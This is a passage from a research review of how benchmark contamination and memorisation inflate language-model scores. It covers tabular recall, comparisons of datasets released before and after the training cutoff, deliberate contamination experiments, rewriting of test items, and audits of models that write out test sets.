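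The comparison between memorised and unseen datasets has weaknesses. GPT-4's training data may have included some of the datasets classed as unseen, without the model memorising enough for the tests to detect. The version in the table had training data up to December 2023, while the census data behind the two ACS datasets dates from 2022, and the model could list the columns of FICO. ICU has only 102 rows, and its standard error of five points could hide a drop as large as the average for the memorised datasets.

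The statistical format hides all the labels, including those such as "educational attainment" that let a model use what it knows about income in general. GPT-4's accuracy on ACS Income falls by 20 points between the task and statistical formats, although nothing suggests that it had memorised the data. A researcher who compared only the original and statistical formats could easily mistake the effect of removing the labels for a sign of contamination.

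### Newer tests on tables

Some of these tables are still in models' memories. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, from August 2026, describes a test in which any method that learned only from the prompt would score zero against the dataset's original labels. Eight conventional methods did score zero, but the language model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for Iris and a breast cancer dataset, and largely for Wine and a banking dataset.

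This kind of recall can depend heavily on how a table looks. In the quiz by Silvestri and colleagues, Qwen-32B correctly answered 79% of the questions about completing rows of Adult, but only 7% after the researchers obfuscated the table. On a blood-donation dataset, where its accuracy started lower, it fell from 38% to 33%. The obfuscation changed far more than a name, so these results show how much recall a thorough disguise can remove, but not which of the changes mattered.

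Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, came closer to separating the cues. They tested GPT-4o-mini, three Qwen3 models and GLM-4.7-Flash, and removed the column names and the task description separately. These cues reduced the number of labelled examples a model needed only when the prompt contained both. Models could do worse with just one than with neither, especially when the prompt included many examples. If a dataset's name works in a similar way, its effect will depend on which other cues are in the prompt, so a figure from one experiment will not apply to every prompt.

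Grushina and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise 24 established datasets and reconstruct missing cells. They classified only two as probably leaked, so memorisation on the scale of Iris may be unusual among ordinary public tables. Their language models did worse on eight newer datasets, but so did TabPFN, a specialised table model from a family trained on synthetic data. The paper gives two different sets of figures for this comparison, but TabPFN's score falls in both, so the newer datasets were probably just harder. Difficulty could also explain why GPT-4 scored lower on the unseen datasets of Bordt and colleagues, but not why reformatting hurt only the memorised ones.

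*From Prompts to Trees* (2026) replaces column names and labels with numbers, and extends the test to six newer datasets. Two of these are synthetic collections from 2025 whose records could not have been in the training data. Masking also had an effect on the newer datasets, which suggests the models were using the meaning of the labels and not just remembered rows. The researchers accept that masking cannot rule out memorisation, because it removes both meaning and familiarity. None of these newer studies changed only the name of the dataset.

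### Forecasting scores from anonymous descriptions

In the study by Park and colleagues, GPT-5 predicts other models' scores on a test, which is closer to a selector's job than taking the test, as the model does in the Kaggle and table experiments. Their dataset, EvalCast, pairs 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o with descriptions of the tests. GPT-5-mini writes each description from the paper that reports the score and the paper that introduced the test's dataset. The description covers the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule and the prompt, but omits the dataset's name and all results. GPT-5 then predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

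| Results to predict | Number | GPT-5's average error | Error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 and 2024 | 767 | 14.7 | 21.4 |
| From 2025 | 1,523 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| Newly released papers, September 2025 | 79 | 15.0 | 25.5 |

Recall of published scores cannot explain the last row. Park and colleagues collected the papers in that row between 5 and 23 September 2025, after GPT-5's release, and made their predictions before search engines had indexed the results. GPT-5 could still have recognised some of the datasets, since a new paper may report scores on an old benchmark.

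To check for this, Park and colleagues split the 2025 results by whether the dataset came from an earlier paper or was introduced in the same paper as the result. GPT-5's error was 14.7 points on the established datasets and 15.1 on the new ones. If individual errors vary by about as much as their average size, the standard error of this difference is around 0.8 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Qwen3-32B had a larger gap, with errors of 19.1 and 20.7 points. Familiarity may have helped a little, but GPT-5 evidently beat the average without it.

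Without the name, a model can still use the format of the test. Park and colleagues took 50 descriptions of multiple-choice or classification tasks and changed only the number of possible answers, from 2 up to 20. GPT-5's predicted scores tended to fall as the number rose in all 50 cases, by 15.6 points on average. This is sensible because guessing gets harder, but nobody ran the altered tests to see whether the real scores would fall as much.

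In another example, Park and colleagues described two sets of word puzzles from a radio programme, one for callers to solve live on air and the other for listeners to think about for a week. GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would get 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones right, and the actual scores were 65% and 6%. According to the descriptions, the live puzzles take seconds and the weekly ones can take days, so a reader could guess which set was harder without having heard of the programme.

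An error of 15 points is large for anyone who needs a score, but choosing tasks may require only a rough idea of which ones are harder. When Park and colleagues compared subsets of the same dataset under identical settings, GPT-5 put them in the right order far more often than chance. They did not test whether it could identify overlapping tasks, which task selection also requires.

Removing a dataset's name from its description did not necessarily make the dataset unrecognisable. Human checkers judged 59 of 60 descriptions anonymous, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. They checked for names and leaked results, and a description can pass that check but still identify one dataset. One sample describes a set of questions made by combining simpler ones through composition, conjunction, superlatives and comparatives, then rewritten by crowd workers. A specialist would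 probably recognise this as ComplexWebQuestions.

Web search made the problem much worse. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 its built-in search tool, roughly 70% of the source papers became identifiable. They switched to a restricted search that excluded those papers, and GPT-5's error on the older results then fell only from 14.7 to 14.0 points. The 70% figure shows that most descriptions contained enough detail to lead back to their source. It is not an estimate of how many datasets GPT-5 recognised unaided, because finding a paper online is easier than recognising it from memory.

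Park and colleagues never gave GPT-5 the same descriptions with the names included, so their results cannot show how much, if at all, names would have reduced its 15-point error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's experiment with GPT-5.5 doesn't show this either, because they also hid the models' names. Restoring the names in EvalCast's 79 September results would be a cleaner test, because GPT-5 could use a name to recall what the dataset contains but not to look up the score it was predicting.

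### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from other changes the researchers made. Bordt and colleagues found the largest drop, but they altered digits, identifiers and labels along with the name. In the comparison closest to isolating the name, GPT-4's accuracy on the memorised datasets fell by 2.4 points from about 85%, a relative loss of around 3%. A relative loss of that size in MLE-bench would have lowered GPT-4o's medal rate by about a quarter of a point, far too little for ten runs to detect. So the two results are compatible even if removing a name does the same small harm in both settings.

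The tasks also differ in what a model could usefully remember. On Titanic, GPT-4 can recall the answer for a particular passenger. A Kaggle agent has to train a model, so at most it can recall a strategy, which it may lack the skill to carry out. In EvalCast, the most useful memory would be the published score, but this did not yet exist for the newest results.

A model may also recognise familiar material from details the researchers left visible, much as some models recognise tests by their format. The Kaggle agent kept its column and file names, and GPT-5 had long descriptions of each test. Even a severe disguise can fail. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), models solved programming tasks after researchers had garbled the text beyond recognition, but did much worse on garbled tasks from datasets they had not seen. The paper attributes this difference to contamination.

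A more recent case shows how much a model can recall from a task alone. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, when prompted to list its instructions for a music-harmony task, gave four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the instructions never mention. It also reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points after small changes to the requirements or starting code of familiar tasks. The changes left the tasks' names intact, so these drops don't measure the effect of the names.

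In all three main experiments, the model still had other information to use after the name was removed. But when GPT-4 ranked tasks for Zhao and colleagues, it saw only the names. Names could therefore matter a great deal in name-only selection, even if removing them from a full description or a set of data files makes little difference.

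## Scores on datasets released before and after training

Researchers can also leave the prompt as it is and compare scores on old and new datasets. If exposure raises zero-shot scores, a model should do better on datasets released before its training cutoff than on equally difficult newer ones, which it cannot have seen. This comparison requires only dates and test scores, so it works even for models whose developers keep their training data secret, but it is hard to find old and new datasets that are equally difficult.

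### Li and Flanigan's comparison

Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets. Five of the models belong to OpenAI's GPT-3 series, from davinci, with training data up to October 2019, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, with data up to September 2021. The other seven are open models with six or seven billion parameters, including OPT, LLaMA and Vicuna. Nine of the datasets, including SST-2, RTE and WNLI, date from before 2021 and belong to GLUE or its successor SuperGLUE. The seven newer datasets cover less familiar topics. For example, NLI4Wills is about legal wills, and the task in FOMC is to classify central-bank statements as hawkish or dovish.

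Li and Flanigan compared each accuracy with a majority baseline, the score from giving every item the dataset's most common label. This baseline is 50.9% on SST-2 and 72.8% on CREPE, a dataset of questions with false presuppositions. The table shows how many model-dataset pairs scored above the baseline, counted from the accuracies in their appendix. The last two rows cover only the four datasets released after some models' training cutoffs and before others'.

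| Datasets | Prompt | Dataset older than the cutoff | Dataset newer than the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (12.5%) |
| All 16 | Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Four on both sides | Zero-shot | 7 of 28 (25%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Four on both sides | Few-shot | 17 of 28 (61%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The differences in the first two rows are significant at the 99% level in Li and Flanigan's test. But the test treats the pairs as independent, and 36 of the 56 newer pairs come from three datasets released in 2023, after all 12 models were trained. If those three datasets are hard for reasons unrelated to their release date, that difficulty affects most of the results in the right-hand column.

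To control for difficulty, Li and Flanigan excluded tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K. They also found no correlation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of smaller models fine-tuned on it (R² = 0.001). This is a reasonable check, but fine-tuning teaches a model the labelling rules, which a zero-shot model has to infer. A dataset with unusual rules can therefore be easy after fine-tuning and hard without it, for example if it uses a label like "hawkish", which needs more explaining than "positive".

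The four datasets released after some models' cutoffs but before others' avoid this problem, because the dataset stays the same and only the model changes. On these datasets, the difference in zero-shot results is much smaller. All seven successes by models with cutoffs after the dataset's release come from OpenAI's three newest models, which were also better at most other tasks, so exposure need not explain their success. NewsMTSC, a 2021 sentiment dataset with two versions, was released after davinci-001's cutoff but before davinci-002's, yet zero-shot accuracy fell from 48.8% with davinci-001 to 34.8% with davinci-002 on one version, and from 50.4% to 34.8% on the other.

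Many of the failures are also weak evidence about whether a model could do the task. The original davinci scored 0.3% on SST-2 without examples and 91.7% with them, while guessing would score about 50%. It evidently could classify the reviews, but without examples it hardly ever gave an answer that the scoring accepted. Of the 56 zero-shot scores on newer datasets, 24 are below 25%, which is worse than guessing between two or three labels. For these pairs, comparing the score with the majority baseline partly tests whether the model answers in the expected form.

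### Three other checks for task contamination

Besides comparing dates, Li and Flanigan searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models built on LLaMA, for phrases typical of each task, and read the matches. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of sentiment classification. Its zero-shot accuracy on SST-2 was 87.3%, against 57.8% for LLaMA, while the two models did about equally well with examples in the prompt. A few training examples may therefore have the same effect as examples in the prompt. However, averaged over both kinds of prompt, Alpaca's gain over LLaMA was larger on CREPE (24.2 points) than on SST-2, although the search found no examples of the CREPE task. General practice in following instructions probably explains some of the gain on SST-2 too.

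In the second check, Li and Flanigan asked the models to produce training examples for each task. Davinci-001 could do this for 3 of the 16 datasets, davinci-002 for 7, and davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13. They counted any suitable example, whether or not it appeared in the dataset. That fits their definition of task contamination, but it makes the check hard to interpret, because a capable model can invent a film review and label it. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced examples for NewsMet, a collection of metaphors in news headlines released well after the model's cutoff. Either the material reached OpenAI early or the model made the examples up. Early access is plausible for FOMC, whose creators tested GPT-3 models on it before releasing it.

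The third check, membership inference, looks for output that matches a dataset exactly. It suits tasks with long answers, so Li and Flanigan used Spider, where a model turns a question into a database query. They left the names of the database's tables and columns out of the prompt. They argue that a model that still reproduced the reference query word for word must have seen it, though a model could guess that a table is called "student". Newer models produced more exact matches, and the number of matches correlated strongly with accuracy when the prompt included the names (R = 0.88). Better models would probably improve on both measures even without contamination, and Li and Flanigan accept that they cannot tell how much of the improvement contamination caused.

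Their best-known result combines two of these methods. Of the 56 newer pairs, 51 also showed no sign of contamination when the model was asked for examples. The model significantly beat the majority baseline in only one of those 51, with or without examples in the prompt. The exception was davinci-001, which scored 50.4% on one version of NewsMTSC against a baseline of 39.7%.

Li and Flanigan (2024) describe such tasks as having "no possibility" of contamination. This is too strong, because asking a model for examples misses some contamination, such as the sentiment examples in Alpaca's data. The confidence intervals in the appendix are about half as wide as they should be, apparently because the calculation used p(1 − p) instead of its square root. Correct intervals would make significant results even rarer, but the one exception would remain significant, at about seven standard errors.

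### Current models on new data

The finding describes models from 2020 to 2023 and no longer holds as a general rule. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the company whose AI had written a text. On a set of 973 English texts, Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 98% of the time, whereas always giving the most common answer, Google, would have been right 38% of the time. Opus may have had relevant practice, because the web now contains plenty of AI-written text, some of it with the model's name attached. The result might therefore not count as zero-shot under Li and Flanigan's strict definition.

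Current models also do well on new problems outside classification. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 91 of 100 mathematics questions from a workshop held four months earlier. No one seems to have repeated Li and Flanigan's full comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. A repeat would need a finer measure than whether a model beats the majority baseline, because current models would probably do that on most datasets, old or new.

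### Newly written twins

A new dataset written to match an old one solves much of the difficulty problem. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without using language models. Zhang and colleagues then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers in the two sets also matched.

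GSM1k was checked against GSM8K in several ways. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models with training data older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models of that generation solve few such problems.

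Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance could explain a difference of three points but not one of eight. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

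Leaked items explain only part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test set. Models that gave it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained to reason through maths problems, had one of the largest drops although it did not give the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet these models showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

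Recent twins of programming benchmarks show larger drops. DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks, which its creators wrote from scratch to limit contamination, according to the research group Epoch AI. MaxxBench changes 89 of them, for example by asking for lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that scores fell on MaxxBench, from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A changed task may be harder because it can add a requirement that the model gets wrong. The paper interprets the drops mainly as a sign that developers tuned their models to the benchmark, which they can do without the test items entering the training data.

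A twin also does not stay new for long. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, in August 2024. Eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company described it as increasingly contaminated.

### Practice on the task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied practice of this kind directly. They kept the benchmarks fixed and compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers had begun to describe adding instructions and question-answer pairs to pre-training data. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the comparison has to allow for that. They fitted this equation to the accuracy A of each model:

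A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r is the accuracy from guessing, and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model further on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was about half a point on each benchmark, which was not significant.

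The practice could have hidden an advantage from leaked items, but a second experiment makes this unlikely. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, usually use the cloze format, which takes the model's answer to be the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer and older models differed by about one point or less. When the researchers listed the four options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, but they were only better at multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, their lead almost disappeared when the questions were in cloze format.

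These models are old too, but the result suggests another explanation for Li and Flanigan's findings. GLUE's tasks appear in instruction collections such as FLAN, and researchers have imitated them for years. A model could therefore have been trained on many examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another without having seen any of RTE's items. It would have seen far fewer examples of classifying statements as hawkish or dovish. Training on such examples still counts as task contamination by Li and Flanigan's definition, but a developer who wanted a useful model would do it on purpose.

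The subject matter may add to the effect. Film reviews are common on the web and often come with a rating, while legal wills with notes on their validity are rare. A model might therefore do better on SST-2 than on NLI4Wills even if it had never encountered SST-2 in training, and fine-tuned accuracy would not reveal this. Comparisons of memorised and unseen tables have a similar problem, because the unseen tables may just be harder.

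### Older and newer multilingual datasets

The October 2026 audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues compares datasets of different ages without requiring them to be equally hard. They had a large Qwen model write nine paraphrases of each item, then tested whether seven recent models did better on the original than on the paraphrases. A model that has memorised an item should depend more on its exact wording. They flagged a model as contaminated on one language version of a dataset if the difference was significant at the 5% level. The table compares how often models were flagged with the average recognition rates from their contamination quiz, where guessing gives 20%.

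| Dataset | Flagged by the paraphrase test | Recognised in the quiz | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 67.9% | 32.6% | Paraphrase detection |
| MGSM | 45.5% | 30.9% | Maths |
| AfriMGSM | 21.0% | 18.4% | Maths |
| IndicParam | 4.3% | 14.7% | Knowledge |
| MMMLU | 2.0% | 19.6% | Knowledge |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% | Knowledge |
| FLORES | 1.2% | – | Translation |
| INCLUDE | 1.0% | 18.8% | Knowledge |
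| MILU | 0.0% | 21.7% | Knowledge |

A test at the 5% level should flag up to about 5% of pairs by chance, so the six datasets from IndicParam down show no clear sign of contamination. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a dataset's age and prominence strongly predict the risk of contamination. PAWS-X and MGSM, which rank highest on both the paraphrase test and the quiz, are indeed older than MILU, INCLUDE and Global MMLU.

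The type of task predicts the results even better than age does. All three datasets with high rates test maths or paraphrase detection, and all five knowledge datasets have low rates. Age also fits some of the results badly. Global MMLU and MMMLU are recent translations of MMLU, whose questions have been public since 2020, yet almost no pairs were flagged. FLORES has a rate of 1.2%, although earlier studies using other methods found that all seven models they tested were contaminated on it.

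PAWS-X is hard to test by paraphrasing because each item requires a model to judge whether two similar sentences mean the same thing. Rewording the sentences can change the details the model has to compare, making the item harder or easier. A small change of wording can also easily spoil a maths problem. If paraphrasing lowered scores on these tasks for such reasons, the test would falsely indicate contamination. Running the test on newly written maths problems, such as GSM1k when it was new, would show how often this happens.

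AfriMGSM allows a rough comparison by date within one dataset, because its English problems date from 2021 and their translations into African languages from 2024. Models recognised 45.7% of the English items and 15.3% of the translations. Exposure would produce such a gap, but Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that their quiz works less well in languages with little training data. In Amharic, the altered copies differed from the originals by only 5.8%, so a model could hardly tell them apart.

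### Drops that appear and disappear

Comparisons by date can mislead in both directions. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on puzzles that people had posted online. All nine did worse on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 points (Claude Opus 5.5) and 24 points (Grok 4.7). At least part of this drop is probably due to the newer puzzles being harder, rather than to less exposure during training. Three of the models, including those two, have training data that extends to June 2026, and they lost about 15 points on average, compared with about 11 for the six that could not have seen the new puzzles. A model with a later cutoff is a useful control in such studies, although it may not have trained on everything posted before that date.

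Steady scores do not prove that a benchmark is clean. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about research papers published over 26 months. Accuracy did not fall for papers published after the models' training cutoffs when a language model wrote the questions, but it did fall when the researchers made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers. They also had a model rephrase questions that had shown a drop in earlier work, without changing the answers, and the drop disappeared. A dataset's age may therefore affect scores only when the question stays close to the wording that the model saw in training.

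That limits what two studies from 2026 can show. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent editions of the exams, which suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason for the high scores. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sharp drop by release year in six models' scores on programming problems. But it plots the average score on all problems from a given year onwards. Even if accuracy fell abruptly at the cutoff, this average would decline gradually as the starting year approached the cutoff, because older problems would drop out one year at a time. The paper's gradual curves are therefore compatible with a sudden fall.

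### Names and items arrive together

A dataset's name, description and labelled items usually appear online at about the same time, followed by other researchers' scores and imitations. A training cutoff therefore includes or excludes most of this material together. Comparing a model's scores on old and new datasets, even perfectly matched ones, could not show whether the model benefited from knowing the name or from having seen the items.

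In the main comparisons, models could not use the dataset's name as a cue. Li and Flanigan's prompt for SST-2 has only "Classify the sentiment:" before the sentence, and Zhang and colleagues used one prompt for both GSM8K and GSM1k. The higher scores on older datasets must have come from recognising the items or the task, from practice, or from easier questions, so they are not evidence that the name "SST-2" would have helped.

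Separating recall of a dataset from inference based on the words in its name would require testing datasets from both sides of the training cutoff, each with and without its name. An unfamiliar name can help only through its words, so a larger benefit from the names of older datasets would suggest recall. A stricter test would present new items under an old name. If a prompt presented GSM1k's problems as GSM8K, a model could use information about GSM8K's format and style but could not recall the answers.

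A similar comparison would work for selectors. GPT-4 and a newer model could both rank the tasks of a benchmark released between their training cutoffs. The newer model might also be better at reasoning about tasks, so both would need to rank the tasks of a second benchmark released after both cutoffs.

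## Contamination on purpose and audits of released models

Release dates give only indirect evidence of what a model saw in training. A researcher can get more direct evidence by training one copy of a model with a benchmark's test items and another without them, then comparing their scores. This shows how much exposure can raise a score. It is harder to tell how much exposure has raised the scores of released models, because auditors rarely have a copy trained without the test items.

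### Adding test items to the training data

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with six mathematics and science benchmarks. An uncontaminated version, trained on 15,000 unrelated reasoning examples, scored 42.5% on average. The contaminated version scored 53.3%. Its training data combined 10,000 unrelated examples with three copies of every benchmark item, each with a worked solution from a stronger model, QwQ-32B.

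The gains in this comparison look uneven. The score rose by 18 points on the 2025 edition of AIME, a US mathematics competition, and not at all on AMC 2023, an easier one. But the two copies were also trained on different amounts of clean data. In a more tightly controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean examples, both with and without three added copies of half the items from each benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in each experiment.

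| Benchmark (items) | 10,000 clean | 10,000 clean + half the items | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean + all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (674) | 44.4 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 40.3 | 49.6 | 41.7 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 24.8 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 23.5 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 34.2 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| AMC 2023 (40) | 63.2 | 74.9 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
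| Average | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.5 | 53.3 |

AMC 2023 has the largest gain in the tighter experiment, at 11.7 points. Its zero gain in the other comparison seems to come from the clean copy, which scored 14 points higher on AMC 2023 than the copy trained on only 10,000 clean examples. Compared with the 10,000-example copy, training on all the items adds between 10 and 19 points on every benchmark, assuming that both experiments used the same 10,000 examples and similar test settings. Three of the benchmarks have only 30 or 40 problems, so differences of several points between them mean little.

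Most of the gain seems to come from the particular items. Training on all of them adds 14.9 points on average. If training on an item raised the score only on that item, training on half of them should add about 7.4 points, but it adds 8.8. The small excess could be noise, or QwQ-32B's solutions may have taught the model something general. Separate scores for the included and excluded items would test this.

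The quality of the leaked answers also affects scores. QwQ-32B solved every AMC problem within 64 attempts but only 57% of the Minerva problems, and where it failed, the training data contained a wrong solution. A model that had memorised all the Minerva solutions in that data would still score only about 57%.

Even after training on each AIME problem about 15 times (three copies, five passes), the model solved only 40% of them. Long solutions are hard to memorise. The same exposure might raise a sentiment score more on SST-2, where each label is a single word, at least for a model with room to improve.

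### Later training, repetition and model size

Wang and colleagues then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The contaminated model then averaged 45.0% or 45.6%, depending on whether the practice problems included benchmark items. They compare this with the clean model's 38.4% before reinforcement learning and conclude that about seven points of inflation remained. A fairer comparison is with the clean model after reinforcement learning on clean problems, which scored 40.5%. The remaining inflation is then 4.5 or 5.1 points, about half of the original 8.8.

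Adding benchmark items only during reinforcement learning did not raise the clean model's score, which was 39.7% with them and 40.5% without. In that phase the model was given the questions and rewards for its answers, but no solutions. The run was short, so longer training on the same questions might raise the score.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, contaminated ten models of 3 to 34 billion parameters with each of five benchmarks separately, at two levels of exposure. Mild contamination meant training once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other examples, while intensive contamination meant training three times on the benchmark alone. The table shows the share of questions on which contamination changed a model's result, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

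| Benchmark | Content | Mild | Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 8% | 13% |
| MMLU | 57 subjects | 12% | 15% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite false answers | 21% | 31% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 25% | 26% |
| RepliQA | Invented people and places | 29% | 40% |

The models generally kept more than 90% of the answers they already had right, so most changes on the last three benchmarks must have been improvements. More exposure had a large effect on RepliQA and almost none on GSM8K. The two versions also differ in how much other material diluted the benchmark, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition.

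Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same contamination. Wang and colleagues trained four existing reasoning models on half the items from their six benchmarks, with no other data. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained 11.8 points on average, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained only 2.7. The 14-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model gained 9.4. When the training data also included clean examples, the Llama-based model gained 6.9 points and the smaller Qwen model lost 0.7. The study had no control copies trained on other problems, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the test items.

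Larger models recite more of their training text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced 0.26% of short English passages from its training data word for word, compared with 0.60% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.13% for the 405-billion-parameter one. These rates cover training text in general, not benchmarks in particular, and they don't measure whether reciting a passage raises a model's score.

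### Rewriting the items

If a benchmark has leaked, researchers can try to save it by rewriting its questions. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways to do this, from swapping in synonyms to having a language model write new questions based on the old ones. They judged each method by two measures:

fidelity = 1 − (share of questions on which a clean model's result differs between the original and the rewritten version)

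resistance = 1 − (share of rewritten questions on which a model's result changes after it trains on the originals)

A method needs to score high on both fidelity and resistance, because a useless method can score high on one. Leaving the questions unchanged gives perfect fidelity, and replacing a maths test with a history test would probably give high resistance. These are the results on MMLU, with resistance measured under intensive contamination.

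| Method | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Reordering the options | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| MPA, a combination of six changes | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions that ask for analysis | 0.666 | 0.964 |

None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning had significantly higher resistance than the original on all the benchmarks. The four methods that wrote new questions had significantly higher resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but they changed clean models' results on roughly a quarter to a third of the questions. Rewriting sometimes makes the original answer wrong, as when MPA turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States.

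A rewrite can have low fidelity even when it tests the same thing as the original question. Reordering the options alone changed clean models' results on 19% of MMLU questions, so part of the loss of fidelity comes from the models' inconsistency.

Low resistance is also ambiguous, because training on a benchmark can teach a model something useful. On GSM8K, resistance stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 however the problems were rewritten, even when they were translated into Chinese. On RepliQA, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 0.60 to 0.96 under intensive contamination. RepliQA's answers are invented facts, and the models apparently could not retrieve them in another language. On GSM8K, the models may have learned how to solve the problems or present the answers, which would carry over to any good rewrite. Training another copy of the model on GSM8K's separate training set would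 show how much of the change came from practice alone.

### Developers' estimates from overlapping text

Developers can search their training data for test items and compare scores on items with and without a match. One version of this comparison, which *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) calls the estimated performance gain, is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items without a match.

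The Llama 3 paper used this measure and found that high overlap went with score gains on PIQA, a test of practical everyday problems, and HellaSwag, but not on SQuAD, a reading test, or MATH, a set of competition problems. The amount of overlap is therefore a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. For example, SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a model may well have seen them before, but the prompt supplies the passage anyway, so having seen it may help little.

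An earlier analysis in *Llama 2* (2023) found signs of a benefit only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, and the 70-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion one. For GPT-3, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* lists gains of about three to seven points on PIQA and DROP (another reading test), where roughly 90% of the items had a match. The comparison therefore depends on the remaining tenth, which may be harder or easier for reasons other than contamination. For instance, a question that repeats a common web text may be easy even for a model that has never seen it.

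Training a model twice, once with the leaked text and once without it, avoids this problem. *DataComp-LM* (2024) searched a training set for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. A model trained on the full data scored 51.8% on MMLU and 77.9% on HellaSwag, and the model trained without the matching text scored no lower on either. The search could have missed reworded items, and other training sets may contain more leaked ones. Still, HellaSwag is the benchmark on which both Llama papers estimated a gain, so their estimates may partly reflect easier items.

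### Models that write out the test

The November 2026 audit in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* needed no access to training data. It gave four open base models ordinary few-shot prompts and let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote other questions from the same test set, with answers. After one question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote 15 more, and 14 matched the originals completely. The model also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

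Reproducing an item from a prompt that contains none of its text is stronger evidence of leakage than completing its second half when given the first. The audit counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 74%, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base.

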